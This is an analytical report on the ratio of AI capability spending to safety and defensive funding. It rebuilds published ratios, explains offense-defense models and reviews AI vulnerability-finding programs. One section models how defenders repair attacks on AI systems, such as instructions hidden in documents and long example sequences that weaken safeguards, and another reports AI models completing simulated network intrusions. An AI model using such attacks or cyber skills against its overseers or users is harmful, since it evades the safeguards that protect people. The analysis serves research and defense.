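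By this measure, AI safety funding did not catch up, because it and research computing at the two labs both grew by a factor of about 3.3. The ratio halved in the comparison with hyperscalers because their capital expenditure, already very large in 2025, grew more slowly. The flat result is better evidence of whether safety research is keeping pace with frontier research, although the OpenAI part of the estimate is so uncertain that the ratio could have risen or fallen moderately.

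The full range for 2026 should also allow for doubts about the grants. Taking the low capability estimate with the bulletin's sum, and the high one with the cautious estimate of $1.28 billion, gives:

- Low end: 40 / 1.852 = about 22
- High end: 53 / 1.28 = about 41

If a single number is necessary, 30 is a good choice. It is about 1.4 times the low end, and the high end is about 1.4 times 30. The ordinary average, 31.5, would do nearly as well here, but it works less well for wide ranges. For a range of 10 to 1,000, the average is 505, which is about fifty times the low end but only about half the high end. Multiplying the two ends and taking the square root gives 100, which is ten times the low end and a tenth of the high end.

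The comparison between safety research and capability research is still imperfect. The capability total leaves out researchers' pay and every other lab, and AI safety funding includes policy work and training courses. Both lower the ratio. The computing total also includes the labs' own safety research, which raises the ratio because it is counted as capability spending.

That last problem could be the largest. The labs don't publish the share of their research computing that goes to safety, but suppose, as an illustration, that it is 5 percent for the two labs in 2026. That would be worth $2.0 billion to $2.7 billion, more than all the charities in the bulletin together expect to give. Moving it from the capability total to the AI safety total would lower the ratio from between 22 and 29 to about 10 or 11. The undisclosed share therefore affects the ratio more than all the uncertainty about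 charitable grants does. Some critics want labs to spend a third of their research budgets on safety, which would make the ratio inside each lab 2 to 1.

Dividing spending on research computing by funding for defensive technology, instead of funding for AI safety, gives a ratio of 160 to 220 for 2025 and 190 to 250 for 2026. These ratios compare research on AI models with sensors, vaccines and secure software, so they are useful mainly to people who regard frontier research itself as the source of new threats.

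### The results compared

All the ratios in the table are to 1. "AI safety grants" means the full sums from the funder bulletin, and "defensive technology" means the middle estimates.

| Capability total | Defense total | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperscaler capital expenditure | AI safety grants | 720 | 390 |
| AI share of that expenditure | AI safety grants | 550 | 300 |
| Venture investment in AI | AI safety grants | over 350 | no full-year figure |
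| Research computing at two labs | AI safety grants | 21–28 | 22–29 |
| Hyperscaler capital expenditure | Defensive technology | 5,500 | 3,400 |
| Hyperscaler capital expenditure | Defensive technology plus AI companies' services at cost | no figure | 1,400 |
| Research computing at two labs | Defensive technology | 160–220 | 190–250 |
| Hyperscaler capital expenditure | Defensive technology plus US biodefense | 140 | 240 |
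| Hyperscaler capital expenditure | AI safety, defensive technology and US biodefense | 120 | 150 |
| Hyperscaler capital expenditure | Information security worldwide | 1.9 | 3.0 |

For 2026, the ratio depends most on whether information security is counted. Counting it instead of AI safety grants divides the ratio by about 130. Using research computing instead of capital expenditure divides it by 14 to 18, and using defensive technology instead of AI safety multiplies it by almost 9. Correcting for the difference between promised and paid grants multiplies it by about 1.4. Switching from one end of the hyperscalers' guidance to the other changes it by less than 3 percent.

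A month spent tracing individual grants could therefore change the ratio less than removing one word from the question would. Tracing is still worthwhile for anyone following a ratio over several years, because a 40 percent change can easily be larger than the trend.

### Rebuilding published ratios

Checking a published ratio means finding who first stated it, recovering the two totals it was computed from, and dividing them again. Comparing the totals with other evidence from the same year also helps.

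One older comparison sets $50 million for reducing AI risk in 2020 against "billions" for building AI. The $50 million matches the top of the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate in *The Precipice* (2020), which was $10 million to $50 million worldwide. "Billions" is too vague to give an exact ratio. Using Ord's range, the ratio is between 40 and 200 if "billions" means $2 billion, and between 200 and 1,000 if it means $10 billion. The comparison supports the claim that capability spending was far larger, but a later author who turns it into a single ratio has made up at least one of the inputs.

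Records are better for the next few years. In 2022, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) granted about $73 million for AI safety. The Survival and Flourishing Fund gave about $7 million, and the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes small grants to individual researchers and new projects, gave about $5 million. About 40 percent of the Long-Term Future Fund's money came from Open Philanthropy. Counting that money only once, the three gave about $83 million.

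A fourth donor, the FTX Future Fund, announced roughly $32 million in AI safety grants between February and August 2022. The cryptocurrency exchange that backed it went bankrupt that November, and recipients may never have received some of the money, so announcements from that time are an unreliable record of funding. Including the announced grants would raise the year's total by almost 40 percent.

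Sources other than these charities contributed an estimated $45 million or so in 2023. Of this, $32 million was the cost of safety teams at four AI companies. The $32 million comes from multiplying guesses of each team's size by about twice the usual salary, to allow for equipment, offices and computing. The teams had between 25 and 95 people in all. Another $10 million came from a US National Science Foundation program. Open Philanthropy had supplied a quarter of that program's budget, so adding the full amount to Open Philanthropy's own grants would count some dollars twice.

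#### 250 to 1

The best documented of the published ratios comes from this period. In *Navigating Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a guide for donors that the charity Founders Pledge published in June 2024, Barnes (2024) concluded that for every dollar invested in making AI safe, $250 went into making it more capable. He explained the inputs three months later in *Tom Barnes on How to Build a Resilient World*, an episode of the Future of Life Institute Podcast. Philanthropists had spent about $100 million on AI safety in 2023, and about $25 billion, 250 times as much, had gone into generative AI systems, which produce text or images.

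The arithmetic is right and both totals cover the same year. The $100 million is also plausible, given that three funders gave $83 million a year earlier. But the $25 billion comes largely from private investment, and companies may not spend the money in the year they raise it. The defense total includes only philanthropy. With the additional $45 million from company teams, government and small donors, the ratio would be about 170. Barnes also mentions that the British government had committed £100 million in 2023 to its AI taskforce, which later became the AI Security Institute. Counting the whole commitment, roughly $125 million, in that year would cut his ratio to about 110.

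Barnes acknowledged this uncertainty. He considered 250 conservative if anything, and guessed that the ratio within companies might be around 100 to 1. He also guessed that safety staff made up 10 to 20 percent of employees at labs such as DeepMind, which implies only four to nine other employees for each safety employee. The two guesses are compatible if most companies had almost no safety staff, as he thought. Bloomberg later counted 373 safety staff among more than 11,000 employees at four labs, or at least 28 other employees for each safety employee, which is between Barnes's two guesses. Many of those other employees work in sales or administration, so the number of capability researchers per safety researcher must be lower.

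Comparing Barnes's ratio with one for 2025 gives only weak evidence that the imbalance has grown, although each ratio is reasonable for its own year. The 2025 ratio is higher, at over 350 (more than $200 billion in venture investment divided by $566 million). But the $200 billion covers every kind of AI company, while Barnes's $25 billion covers only generative AI. The funder bulletin may also be more complete than his count.

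A similar problem affects the defense total for 2024. The forum post *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (orders of magnitude, or factors of ten) cites an estimate of just over $100 million for worldwide AI safety spending that year. Coefficient reports that it alone committed $168 million to its AI work in 2024, and its comparison with climate philanthropy implies $450 million to $750 million for the field. With the same capability total, the lowest and highest of these figures would produce ratios that differ by a factor of about seven.

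The post also cites an analysis by the economist Charles Jones, which suggests that the United States should spend 3,000 to 15,000 times more on AI safety. This figure compares the recommended amount with actual safety spending. It could be mistaken for a ratio of capabilities spending to safety spending, but it doesn't measure what companies spend on capabilities.

#### A year of safety budgets and a day at the labs

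The investor Nathan Benaich publishes a yearly review of AI, and *State of AI Report 2025* (Benaich, 2025) came out on October 9. Its launch essay, *The State of AI 2025* (Air Street Press, 2025), puts the combined 2025 spending of 11 major American AI safety organizations at $133 million, less than frontier labs "burn in a day".

Multiplying $133 million by 365 gives $48.5 billion, so the claim is true only if the labs spend at least that much in a year. OpenAI's costs for 2025 were $34 billion and Anthropic's operating expenses were $12.65 billion, which together make $46.65 billion, or about $128 million a day. That is just short, but adding Google DeepMind or xAI would almost certainly bring the total above $48.5 billion. The claim is therefore correct if "burn" means spending.

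In finance, however, "burn" normally means the cash a company loses after counting its revenue. OpenAI's costs exceeded its revenue by about $21 billion in 2025. Adding all of Anthropic's operating expenses, without subtracting its revenue, brings the total to only about $92 million a day. By this definition, the claim is false for these two labs alone and would be true only if there were large losses elsewhere.

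Either way, the claim compares the labs' entire costs, including customer service and sales, with the budgets of 11 organizations in one country. Using only the two labs' spending on research computing as the numerator gives a yearly ratio between 90 and 120, well below the 365 that the claim implies. The $133 million is what organizations spend, whereas the funder bulletin measures what donors give, so adding the two would count the same money twice.

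#### 2,000 to 1

The ratio of 2,000 to 1 has spread through interviews with Tristan Harris, a critic of the technology industry. Shortform's *AI Expert Warns*, a summary of one interview, credits the computer scientist Stuart Russell with saying that $2,000 goes into making AI more powerful for every dollar that goes into making it safe. StationLM's *The Great Simplification with Nate Hagens* summarizes another interview and credits Russell with an analysis of the gap between capability and safety research. Neither summary gives the two totals or a year for the ratio, so there is no calculation to check.

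The wording makes a large difference. If the ratio concerns research, the $12 billion to $16 billion that two labs spent on research computing in 2025 would imply $6 million to $8 million for safety. The 11 American organizations alone spent more than 16 times as much. If the ratio concerns all investment, the hyperscalers' capital expenditure would imply about $205 million for safety in 2025. That is still less than Coefficient committed that year, but close enough that a narrower definition of safety could account for the difference.

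Dividing $200 billion of venture investment in 2025 by the estimated $100 million for AI safety in 2024 also gives 2,000. But the two figures are from different years, the safety estimate was probably too low, and there is no evidence that Russell used this calculation. Many pairs of numbers have a ratio of 2,000, so finding one doesn't show where a claim came from. The figure should be left out of serious comparisons until someone produces the original analysis.

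#### An error in the division

Some errors need no tracing at all. A web page that puts the ratio at 10,000 to 1 gives its inputs as $100 billion for capabilities and $250 million to $400 million for safety. Those inputs give:

- 100 / 0.4 = 250
- 100 / 0.25 = 400

The stated ratio is therefore 25 to 40 times too high. A ratio of 10,000 would require either safety funding of $10 million, given $100 billion of capability spending, or capability spending of $2.5 trillion to $4 trillion, given the stated safety funding. A reader can find this mistake in a few seconds if the page prints both totals, which is a good reason to trust even an unimpressive ratio with visible inputs over one without them.

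### Checklist

- Are both totals there, and do they give the stated ratio when divided?
- Who first stated the ratio, and for which year?
- Do the two totals cover the same year and the same part of the world?
- Is each side money promised or money paid, and over how many years?
- Does the capability total pay for research, for data centers, or for everything AI companies do?
- Does the defense total cover AI safety, defensive technology or both?
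- Does it leave out governments or companies, and would adding them change the conclusion?
- Could the same dollar appear twice, or appear on both sides?
- If the claim is that the ratio has risen or fallen, did both years use the same definitions?
- How much does the ratio change under the most reasonable alternative definition?

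## What a spending ratio can and cannot say about offense and defense

A ratio can meet every item on that checklist and still not show whether defenders will succeed. Judging that also requires at least two other numbers, the share of capability investment that helps attackers and how much a dollar of defense achieves compared with a dollar of attack. Economists and security researchers have built models that show how much these numbers matter, though several of the models don't compare the two sides' budgets.

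### From a ratio to a chance of winning

A contest success function is a formula that gives the expected result of a conflict from what each side puts into it. The simplest version assumes that a dollar does equal work on both sides. If the defender spends D and the attacker spends O, then

defender's chance = D / (D + O).

Equal budgets give the defender a 50 percent chance, and a defender who outspends the attacker three to one has a 75 percent chance.

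The result of this formula depends on how much of the spending counts as offense. Hyperscalers plan $730 billion of capital expenditure for 2026, and funders expect to give $1.78 billion for AI safety, a figure that includes small corrections to the list. If all the capital expenditure counts as offense, the defender's chance is 1.78 / (1.78 + 730), or 0.2 percent. But the data centers also serve ordinary businesses and defenders. If only 0.1 percent of the money serves attackers, they have $0.73 billion and the defender's chance is 71 percent.

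| Share of capital expenditure that serves attackers | Attack spending | Defender's chance |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $730 billion | 0.2% |
| 10% | $73 billion | 2.4% |
| 1% | $7.3 billion | 20% |
| 0.1% | $0.73 billion | 71% |
| 0.01% | $0.073 billion | 96% |

Attackers and defenders are even if 0.24 percent of capability spending helps attackers. Nobody knows whether the real share is above or below that, so a ratio of 410 to 1 is compatible with either near-certain defeat or a comfortable lead for defenders. Capability totals also exclude some of what attackers spend, such as the salaries of government hackers.

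Effectiveness matters just as much as the share. Let R be the spending ratio, s the share of the capability total that serves attackers, and e the work that a dollar of defense does compared with a dollar of attack. Then

defender's chance = 1 / (1 + sR/e).

With R = 410, s = 0.001 and e = 1, this gives the same 71 percent. If a defensive dollar is ten times as effective as an offensive one, the chance rises to 96 percent, and if it is a tenth as effective, the chance falls to 20 percent. A tenfold error in s or e therefore distorts the result as much as a tenfold error in R, and only R can be calculated from published accounts. Replacing AI safety funding with the middle estimate for defensive technology, $215 million, lowers the chance from 71 percent to 23 percent.

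The 71 percent figure also depends on assumptions about how much a lead in spending affects the outcome and what counts as a contest. Squaring both budgets before applying the formula, which suits contests that the bigger spender nearly always wins, raises the figure to 86 percent, while taking their square roots lowers it to 61 percent. If 71 percent is the chance of stopping a single intrusion, the chance of stopping ten independent attempts in a row is about 3 percent.

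### When both sides spend more

Doubling both budgets leaves D / (D + O) unchanged, because it depends only on their ratio. Some definitions of the offense-defense balance have the same property. The political scientist Sean Lynn-Jones describes the balance as 3 to 1 if a state must spend $3 million to defeat a neighbor that has spent $1 million on defense. By that ratio, a state would need to spend $6 million to defeat a neighbor that has spent $2 million. Glaser and Kaufmann, in *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*, compare the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory with the cost of the defender's deployed forces. Their ratio, however, can change as the defender spends more. It also has little to do with total budgets, since it counts only what the attacker would need for a particular conquest.

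Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, drop the assumption of a fixed ratio altogether. They use a general function F(A, D), which gives the attacker's expected success for any pair of investments, and ask what happens to it as both investments grow. One of their examples concerns zero-days, software flaws that attackers can use because the developers don't know about them. An attacker gains a zero-day by finding a flaw that the defender has missed. If a program has N flaws and one unit of effort finds one flaw on average, then

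expected zero-days = A × (N − D) / N,

where A and D are each side's effort, up to a maximum of N. The table applies the formula to a program with 100 flaws.

| Defender's effort | Zero-days if the attacker's effort is equal | Zero-days if the attacker's effort is ten times as great |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 48 |
| 10 | 9 | 90 |
| 50 | 25 | 50 |
| 90 | 9 | 10 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 |

The ratio stays the same down each column, but the attacker's position first improves and then collapses. When both sides search only a little, they mostly find different flaws, so more searching gives the attacker more zero-days. Later, the defender has found so many flaws that few are left for the attacker to find alone. A tenfold advantage makes the attacker far more dangerous when effort is low, but it makes no difference once the defender has found all 100 flaws.

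Garfinkel and Dafoe find the same pattern in a model of ground invasion and use a wall to explain it. A wall along half of a border does little good because the attacker goes around it, so a wall along the whole border is much more than twice as useful. France's Maginot Line stopped short of the Belgian border, partly because of cost, and Germany took advantage of the gap in 1940. If both countries had invested twice as much, the result might well have favored France.

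#### Conditions for a defensive advantage

The pattern appears whenever four conditions hold together, although it can also arise without them:

- Full protection at any one weak point leaves the attacker with almost nothing to gain there.
- A defender with enough money can fully protect every weak point.
- At some lower level of spending, the attacker can find at least one point where protection is too thin.
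- The attack as a whole achieves almost nothing if it fails at every point, but achieves something if it succeeds at even one.

Missile defense probably fails the condition that a defender can protect everything. Suppose a ship fires two interceptors at each incoming missile, each interceptor works half the time, and every missile that gets through hits the ship. On average, 4 missiles then produce one hit and 40 produce ten, even though the defender launches twice as many projectiles as the attacker in both cases. More interceptors per missile would help, but Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that a ship could ever surround itself with a complete screen, because the interceptors would get in one another's way. Without such a screen, growth on both sides favors the attacker at every level.

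Missiles are outside the definition of defensive technology, but the arithmetic applies to any protection that works only part of the time. Garfinkel and Dafoe leave phishing (tricking people into giving up passwords or access) and attacks with pathogens to future work. Phishing may resemble missile defense more than software repair, because a trained employee will still sometimes click on the wrong link. Pathogens are harder to classify, because clean air in every crowded building might come close to complete protection against airborne diseases but would not protect against contaminated food.

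Software doesn't clearly meet the conditions either. Garfinkel and Dafoe assume that no new flaws appear while both sides search, but real developers add code all the time. They conclude that automated search would decisively favor defenders in the long run only if it found a large majority of flaws faster than developers introduced new ones. They consider the short-run effect ambiguous, because more searching helps attackers while most flaws remain undiscovered, but if both sides use similar tools, they tend to find the same flaws, which helps defenders. The security researcher Eric Rescorla argued in 2005 that attackers seldom rediscover the flaws that defenders find, so searching for them achieves little. Garfinkel and Dafoe's model supports his conclusion at low levels of effort, since a defender who finds 5 of 100 flaws removes only 5 percent of what the attacker would have gained.

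Investment in AI can also produce better tools for finding flaws, which Garfinkel and Dafoe treat as an increase in both sides' effort. If attackers and defenders adopt a new model that finds flaws twice as fast, both move down the table. This helps defenders only if they are already past the worst point, which for equal effort comes when each side has found half the flaws.

### How long discovery and repair take

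In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, a flaw becomes harmless as soon as the defender finds it, and the conflict takes place in one round. Real defenders have to repair what they find and keep it repaired. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (Majumdar and Chavan, 2026) models that process over many rounds. It focuses on AI systems such as an assistant that reads documents for its user and may obey malicious instructions hidden in one of them.

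Their basic result rests on these assumptions:

- The set of possible attacks is finite and doesn't change. Its size is N.
- In each round, testing has a chance of at least ε of finding any given attack that still works.
- Defenders repair every attack they find before the next round begins.
- No later update undoes a repair.

A given attack then survives one round with a probability of at most 1 − ε, and t rounds with a probability of at most (1 − ε)^t. The chance that at least one of the N attacks survives can't exceed the sum of their separate chances, N(1 − ε)^t, which is itself no larger than N·e^(−εt). If δ is the chance of failure that the defender will accept, the defender needs at most

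t = ln(N/δ) / ε

rounds, rounded up. Take 10,000 possible attacks, a 5 percent chance of finding each one per round, and an accepted failure chance of 1 percent. The bound is ln(1,000,000) / 0.05, or 277 rounds.

| Change to the example | Rounds needed, at most |
|---|---|
| None | 277 |
| Double the discovery rate, to 10 percent | 139 |
| Ten times as many attacks | 323 |
| Failure chance of 0.1 percent instead of 1 percent | 323 |
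| Repairs that work only half the time | 553 |

Doubling the discovery rate halves the wait, while ten times as many attacks lengthen it by only 17 percent. The row for imperfect repairs uses Majumdar and Chavan's extension, which multiplies the discovery rate by the chance that a repair works and assumes that failed repairs don't damage earlier ones. The formula doesn't include the attacker's budget, and the defender's budget matters only to the extent that it raises ε or makes repairs more reliable.

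Additional attacks have a small effect only if ε stays fixed, which is a generous assumption. If a testing team checks one of 10,000 attacks at random each round, its chance of finding any particular attack in that round is 1 in 10,000. The bound is then about 138,000 rounds. With 100,000 attacks, it is about 1.6 million, nearly twelve times as many. To keep ε at 5 percent as the number of attacks grows, the team has to expand its testing or use tools that cover many attacks at once.

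Better repairs can matter more than a larger team. Majumdar and Chavan consider families of attacks, such as many wordings of the same malicious request, that a single repair can stop. If defenders make one random check per round and have to repair each attack separately, covering 10,000 attacks takes about 98,000 rounds on average. If the same attacks form 100 equal families, it takes about 519 rounds. A grant for research on general repairs could therefore improve defense far more than an equal grant for routine testing, even though both add the same amount to total defense spending.

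#### A growing set of attacks

Complete coverage is no longer guaranteed when the set of possible attacks keeps growing. Majumdar and Chavan's main example is the amount of text that an AI model can take in at once. Raising that limit makes new attacks possible, including ones that use a long series of examples to weaken the model's safeguards. As long as testing retains some chance of finding each attack after it becomes possible, defenders will almost certainly block each one eventually, but there may never be a time when they have blocked them all.

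If defenders faced an endless list of attacks and blocked one per round, in order, they would block the millionth attack in round 1,000,000. They would eventually block every attack, but after any round an endless list would remain, and a patient attacker would need only one attack from it. More money could help defenders block each attack sooner, but the remaining list would still be endless.

"Sooner or later" is also little reassurance when a first attack can do great harm. Majumdar and Chavan point out that a defender who learns about an attack from an incident can prevent a repeat but can't undo the damage. Such damage is tolerable for many software faults but not for an engineered pandemic.

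They checked their main coverage theorems with Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs, so the mathematics is probably sound. The assumptions are less secure because they rule out reversals, and further training can weaken safeguards that a model already had. They recommend that defenders keep a growing collection of past attacks and test every update against all of it, along with harmless requests that the system should still accept.

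### The cheapest spending that deters an attacker

Defenders may not need to repair everything if attackers decide that searching isn't worth the trouble. Majumdar and Chavan study this possibility with a second model, which concerns a race to find a single flaw. The defender moves first and chooses how fast to discover flaws and how fast to repair a system after a break-in. The attacker observes those choices and decides how much effort to put into searching. The chance that the attacker wins the race is

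attacker's discovery rate / (attacker's discovery rate + defender's discovery rate),

which is a contest success function with speeds in place of budgets. The attacker benefits for as long as the break-in lasts, so fast repair makes winning less valuable. A rational attacker doesn't search at all if

defender's discovery rate × repair rate ≥ v × r / c.

Here v is what the attacker gains per unit of time from a working exploit, r is how quickly a unit of effort finds one, and c is the cost of that unit.

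In the units of Majumdar and Chavan's numerical examples, v is 4 and both r and c are 1, so the product of the two defensive rates has to reach 4. Both rates start at 1. If raising either one by a unit costs 1, raising discovery alone to 4 would cost 3, while the cheapest solution, raising both rates to 2, would cost 2. In general, the defender should buy more of whichever capability is cheaper but usually some of each, because the rates multiply.

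A more dangerous attacker can reduce the best defense budget, because deterrence isn't always worth its price. Suppose the defender loses 8 for each unit of time that the system stays compromised, as in the same examples. If better AI makes attackers four times as productive, the threshold rises from 4 to 16 and the cheapest deterrent costs 6 instead of 2. By Majumdar and Chavan's formulas, the defender should no longer buy it. The best plan is to spend about 1.5, a quarter less than before, all of it on faster repair, and to accept a 60 percent chance of compromise.

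That result depends on numbers that Majumdar and Chavan describe as illustrative and did not fit to data on real attacks. It also assumes that AI does not lower the cost of discovery and repair. Still, it is a useful warning against treating a low defense total as proof of neglect. Sometimes a defender spends little because the next improvement would cost more than it saves. In that case, research that makes repair cheaper might do more good than a larger grant.

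### How much a single organization should spend

A company that adopts AI for its own work also creates new ways for attackers to get in. Choi (2026), in *The Security Cost of Intelligence*, models a company that decides how widely to use AI and how much to spend on protecting it. The model has four quantities:

- α is deployment, meaning how widely the company uses AI.
- d is spending on security, such as monitoring and responding to incidents.
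- θ is the capability of the AI.
- λ is the scale of the loss if a breach occurs, which depends on how well the company's systems limit the damage.

The chance of a breach is α / (α + d), another contest success function, with deployment in the place of the attacker's spending. A breach costs λαθ. The company therefore wants to minimize the sum of its security spending and its expected loss,

d + λαθ × α / (α + d).

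The best choice is

d = α(√(λθ) − 1)

if λθ is greater than 1, and no spending on AI security otherwise. The remaining chance of a breach is then 1/√(λθ).

| λθ | Best defense per unit deployed | Remaining chance of a breach |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | √4 − 1 = 1 | 50% |
| 16 | √16 − 1 = 3 | 25% |

Making the AI four times as capable, with λ unchanged, triples the defense each unit of deployment needs. The units are abstract, so the 3 doesn't mean a company should spend three dollars on security for each dollar it spends on AI. The breach chances apply to the additional exposure AI creates, so a 50 percent chance doesn't mean half of all companies will suffer a major breach.

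The company can also respond by using less AI. Choi adds the benefits of deployment to the model, including a term for how ready the company is to use AI productively. If λ and readiness are both 4, raising capability from 1 to 4 cuts the best deployment from 2 units to 1, while security spending rises from 2 to 3. At a capability of 9, the benefits outweigh the added danger, so the best deployment returns to 2 and security spending rises to 10. A company in the middle of this range protects itself partly by using less AI, and defense spending figures don't measure that.

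These conclusions depend on Choi's assumption that more capable AI comes with wider access to data and more authority to act. Companies can weaken that link by giving a system only the access each task requires. Better AI then need not cause larger losses, and the extra defense becomes unnecessary. On the other hand, the model may understate risk, because attackers can try many entry points at once while defenders have to watch them all. In a variant that allows for this, wider deployment raises the chance of a breach even when the company spends the optimal amount on security.

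#### The 37 percent limit

Choi's model builds on *The Economics of Information Security Investment* (Gordon and Loeb, 2002), probably the best-known treatment of how much an organization should spend to protect its information. Gordon and Loeb begin with the expected loss if the organization spends nothing extra, which is the chance of a breach multiplied by its cost. Each additional dollar reduces the chance of a breach by less than the one before, so at some point another dollar of spending saves less than a dollar. For two broad families of formulas relating spending to the chance of a breach, they prove that the best investment never exceeds 1/e, or about 37 percent, of the expected loss.

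In one of their examples, the company expects to lose $400,000 without new protection. Spending $100,000 halves the chance of a breach, and spending $300,000 cuts it to a quarter of its original level. The best investment is $100,000, which leaves an expected loss of $200,000 and a total cost of $300,000. Spending $300,000 would reduce the expected loss to $100,000 but raise the total cost to $400,000, the same as spending nothing.

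The company in Choi's model stays under the same limit. At λθ = 4, it faces a loss of 4 per unit deployed if it has no defense, and it spends 1 on defense, or 25 percent of that loss. At λθ = 16, it spends 3 out of 16, or 19 percent. The best defense budget grows with the potential loss, but more slowly.

Gordon and Loeb also show that a company shouldn't always spend the most on protecting its most vulnerable information. Under one family of their formulas, a company facing a potential loss of $400,000 should invest only if an attack has roughly a 10 to 70 percent chance of succeeding. Below that range the information is already safe enough, and above it protection costs too much for the small improvement it brings.

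The 37 percent limit has often been used as a rule of thumb, but its scope is narrow. *Investing in Cybersecurity* (2016), a guide to applying the model, notes that mathematicians have extended the rule to many more formulas, while other researchers have found cases where it fails. Gordon and Loeb hold the threat fixed, so the company in their model can make attacks less likely to succeed but can't discourage anyone from attacking. If attackers can respond, the best investment can exceed the limit. In Majumdar and Chavan's example with a threshold of 4, the expected loss without new spending is 4 and the best deterrent costs 2, or 50 percent of that loss.

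Gordon and Loeb explicitly exclude national assets, public assets and catastrophic losses from their analysis. A company can treat a 1 percent chance of losing $100 million as equivalent to a certain loss of $1 million, but few people would treat a small chance of a deadly pandemic that way. Their basic model also counts only the company's own losses, so the best budget for society can be larger. The model therefore does not justify setting total defense spending at 37 percent of the expected damage from AI-enabled attacks.

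### What the models compare defense with

The models differ in many ways, but they all compare defense with attack effort, exposure or expected loss. None includes total investment in AI, though that investment can affect the result by changing a quantity they do include.

| Model | What defense has to match | How AI investment could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Simple contest success function | The attacker's spending | Attackers or defenders get more from each dollar |
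| Garfinkel and Dafoe | The attacker's effort and the number of weak points | Both sides search faster, and developers may add new flaws |
| Majumdar and Chavan on coverage | The number of possible attacks | Testing speeds up, but more capable systems allow new attacks |
| Majumdar and Chavan on deterrence | The value, speed and cost of attacking | Attackers find flaws sooner, or repair becomes cheaper |
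| Choi | Deployment and the scale of losses | Companies give more capable systems wider access |
| Gordon and Loeb | The expected loss | Breaches become more likely or more costly |

If the hyperscalers raised their capital expenditure from $730 billion to $1 trillion and used the extra data centers entirely for video recommendations, the ratio to AI safety funding would rise from 410 to about 560, but defenders would be no worse off under any of these models. If instead someone released a free tool that made attackers ten times as productive, the ratio would stay at 410 while the deterrence threshold rose tenfold. Telling which case is closer to the truth requires measuring what attacks and defenses cost.

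## Evidence on whether defenders turn money and better models into protection

Computer security offers the best measurements of what defense costs. Since 2025, a government competition and several company programs have published how many software flaws AI systems found and how many were fixed. These results help test two assumptions behind treating a high ratio as a warning: that spending on AI capabilities helps attackers more than defenders, and that money is what limits defense.

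People interpret this evidence in three ways. Some think better models also help defenders, so the funding ratio overstates the gap. Others expect attackers to benefit sooner or more cheaply. Still others think protection is limited mainly by the number of people who can fix software and get the fixes installed.

### What defenders gain from better models

A model that can find security flaws in a program can help the program's owner fix them for every user. DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge tested this idea under controlled conditions by planting 63 flaws in real open-source programs. In the final, in August 2025, systems built by seven teams worked for about 143 hours without human help. Together they found 54 of the planted flaws (86 percent) and patched 43 (68 percent), up from 37 and 25 percent in the semifinal a year earlier, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection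 point for cyber defense* (2025). DARPA also reports that they found 18 flaws that nobody had planted and patched 11 of those. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a study of the competition's records, count 25 such flaws and 12 patches.

DARPA announced an average cost of $152 per task and compared it with bug bounties, which can reach hundreds of thousands of dollars. But DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* shows that a task was any successful submission, including one that only demonstrated a flaw. The teams spent $359,000 on computing and AI models and patched 54 flaws (43 planted and 11 real), which comes to about $6,600 per patched flaw. One good system working alone might have cost less, since several teams often repaired the same flaw. The $6,600 figure also leaves out the cost of building the systems, which DARPA rewarded with $29.5 million in prizes.

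The finalists then began working on real software, with DARPA offering up to $1.4 million in further prizes. By March 2026, according to the trade publication Cybersecurity Dive, they had found 83 flaws in more than 30 projects, including Android and Linux, and earned $830,000, which works out to $10,000 per flaw.

Project Glasswing gave a stronger model to organizations that write much of the world's important software. Anthropic reports that by late May 2026, about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity in their own systems. Several said they were finding flaws over ten times as fast as before. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser. An older Claude model had found 22 in two weeks during an earlier collaboration (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026, *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox’s security*).

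Anthropic has not published a cost per flaw, but its limit of $100 million in credits gives a rough ceiling. If the partners had used all the credits, 10,000 serious flaws would have cost $10,000 each in credits at list price. The real figure was probably far lower, because the partners had only had a few weeks to use the credits. These figures exclude the partners' staff time.

A repair can also ruin an attack that somebody has already prepared, which is when a defender's search for flaws is most useful. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026) describes a Firefox flaw that one of the company's models found during safety tests. Mozilla patched it two days before a public hacking contest, and five of the six entrants registered to attack Firefox withdrew. Nobody broke into the browser at the event. OpenAI has an interest in telling this story, but the withdrawals suggest that several entrants were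 relying on that flaw.

Companies that own their code can repair it quickly. In three weeks, users of Anthropic's Claude Security tool patched more than 2,100 flaws with a model already on general sale. Help Net Security's *OpenAI wants AI to fix vulnerabilities, not just find them* reports a much larger count for OpenAI's Codex Security, more than 500,000 findings fixed, but software determined automatically which findings had been fixed.

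Automatic checks miss many faulty patches. Zhang and colleagues gave two simple AI agents the planted flaws from the competition and inputs that triggered them. One agent's patches passed every automatic test for 53 flaws, but human reviewers rejected its work on 20 of them. For the other agent, they rejected 26 of 57. Some patches stopped the crash but left the underlying flaw in place, while others changed what the program did. The agents used $341 worth of AI model time, and checking their work by hand took two person-weeks, or about $8,000 at an assumed $100 an hour. More elaborate systems did better, though not all of them did. Patch accuracy was 84 percent for the winner of the final and 23 percent for one of its rivals.

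Spending on AI capabilities has clearly contributed to defense at an organization like Mozilla, which owns its code and employs people to repair it. A ratio that counts all capability spending as offense therefore overstates the gap between offense and defense. Nobody knows by how much, because criminals don't publish how many flaws they find.

### How soon attackers get similar models

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measures progress in AI cyber capability by how long a human expert would need to do the tasks that a model completes 80 percent of the time. In February 2026, it estimated that this task length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, which is nearly a sixfold increase each year (*How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*). Three months earlier, it had estimated a doubling every 8 months. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends by a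 wide margin. Lyptus Research, a safety research firm, used a similar method and found a doubling every 5.7 months since 2024 (The Decoder, *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*).

These estimates become less certain as the tasks get longer, since only six of AISI's tasks would take an expert eight hours or more. AISI also runs simulated attacks on whole networks. A version of Mythos Preview completed one of these, which would take an expert about 20 hours, in 6 of 10 attempts. But the model started with access to the network, which nobody was defending, so the result doesn't show that it could defeat a bank's security team.

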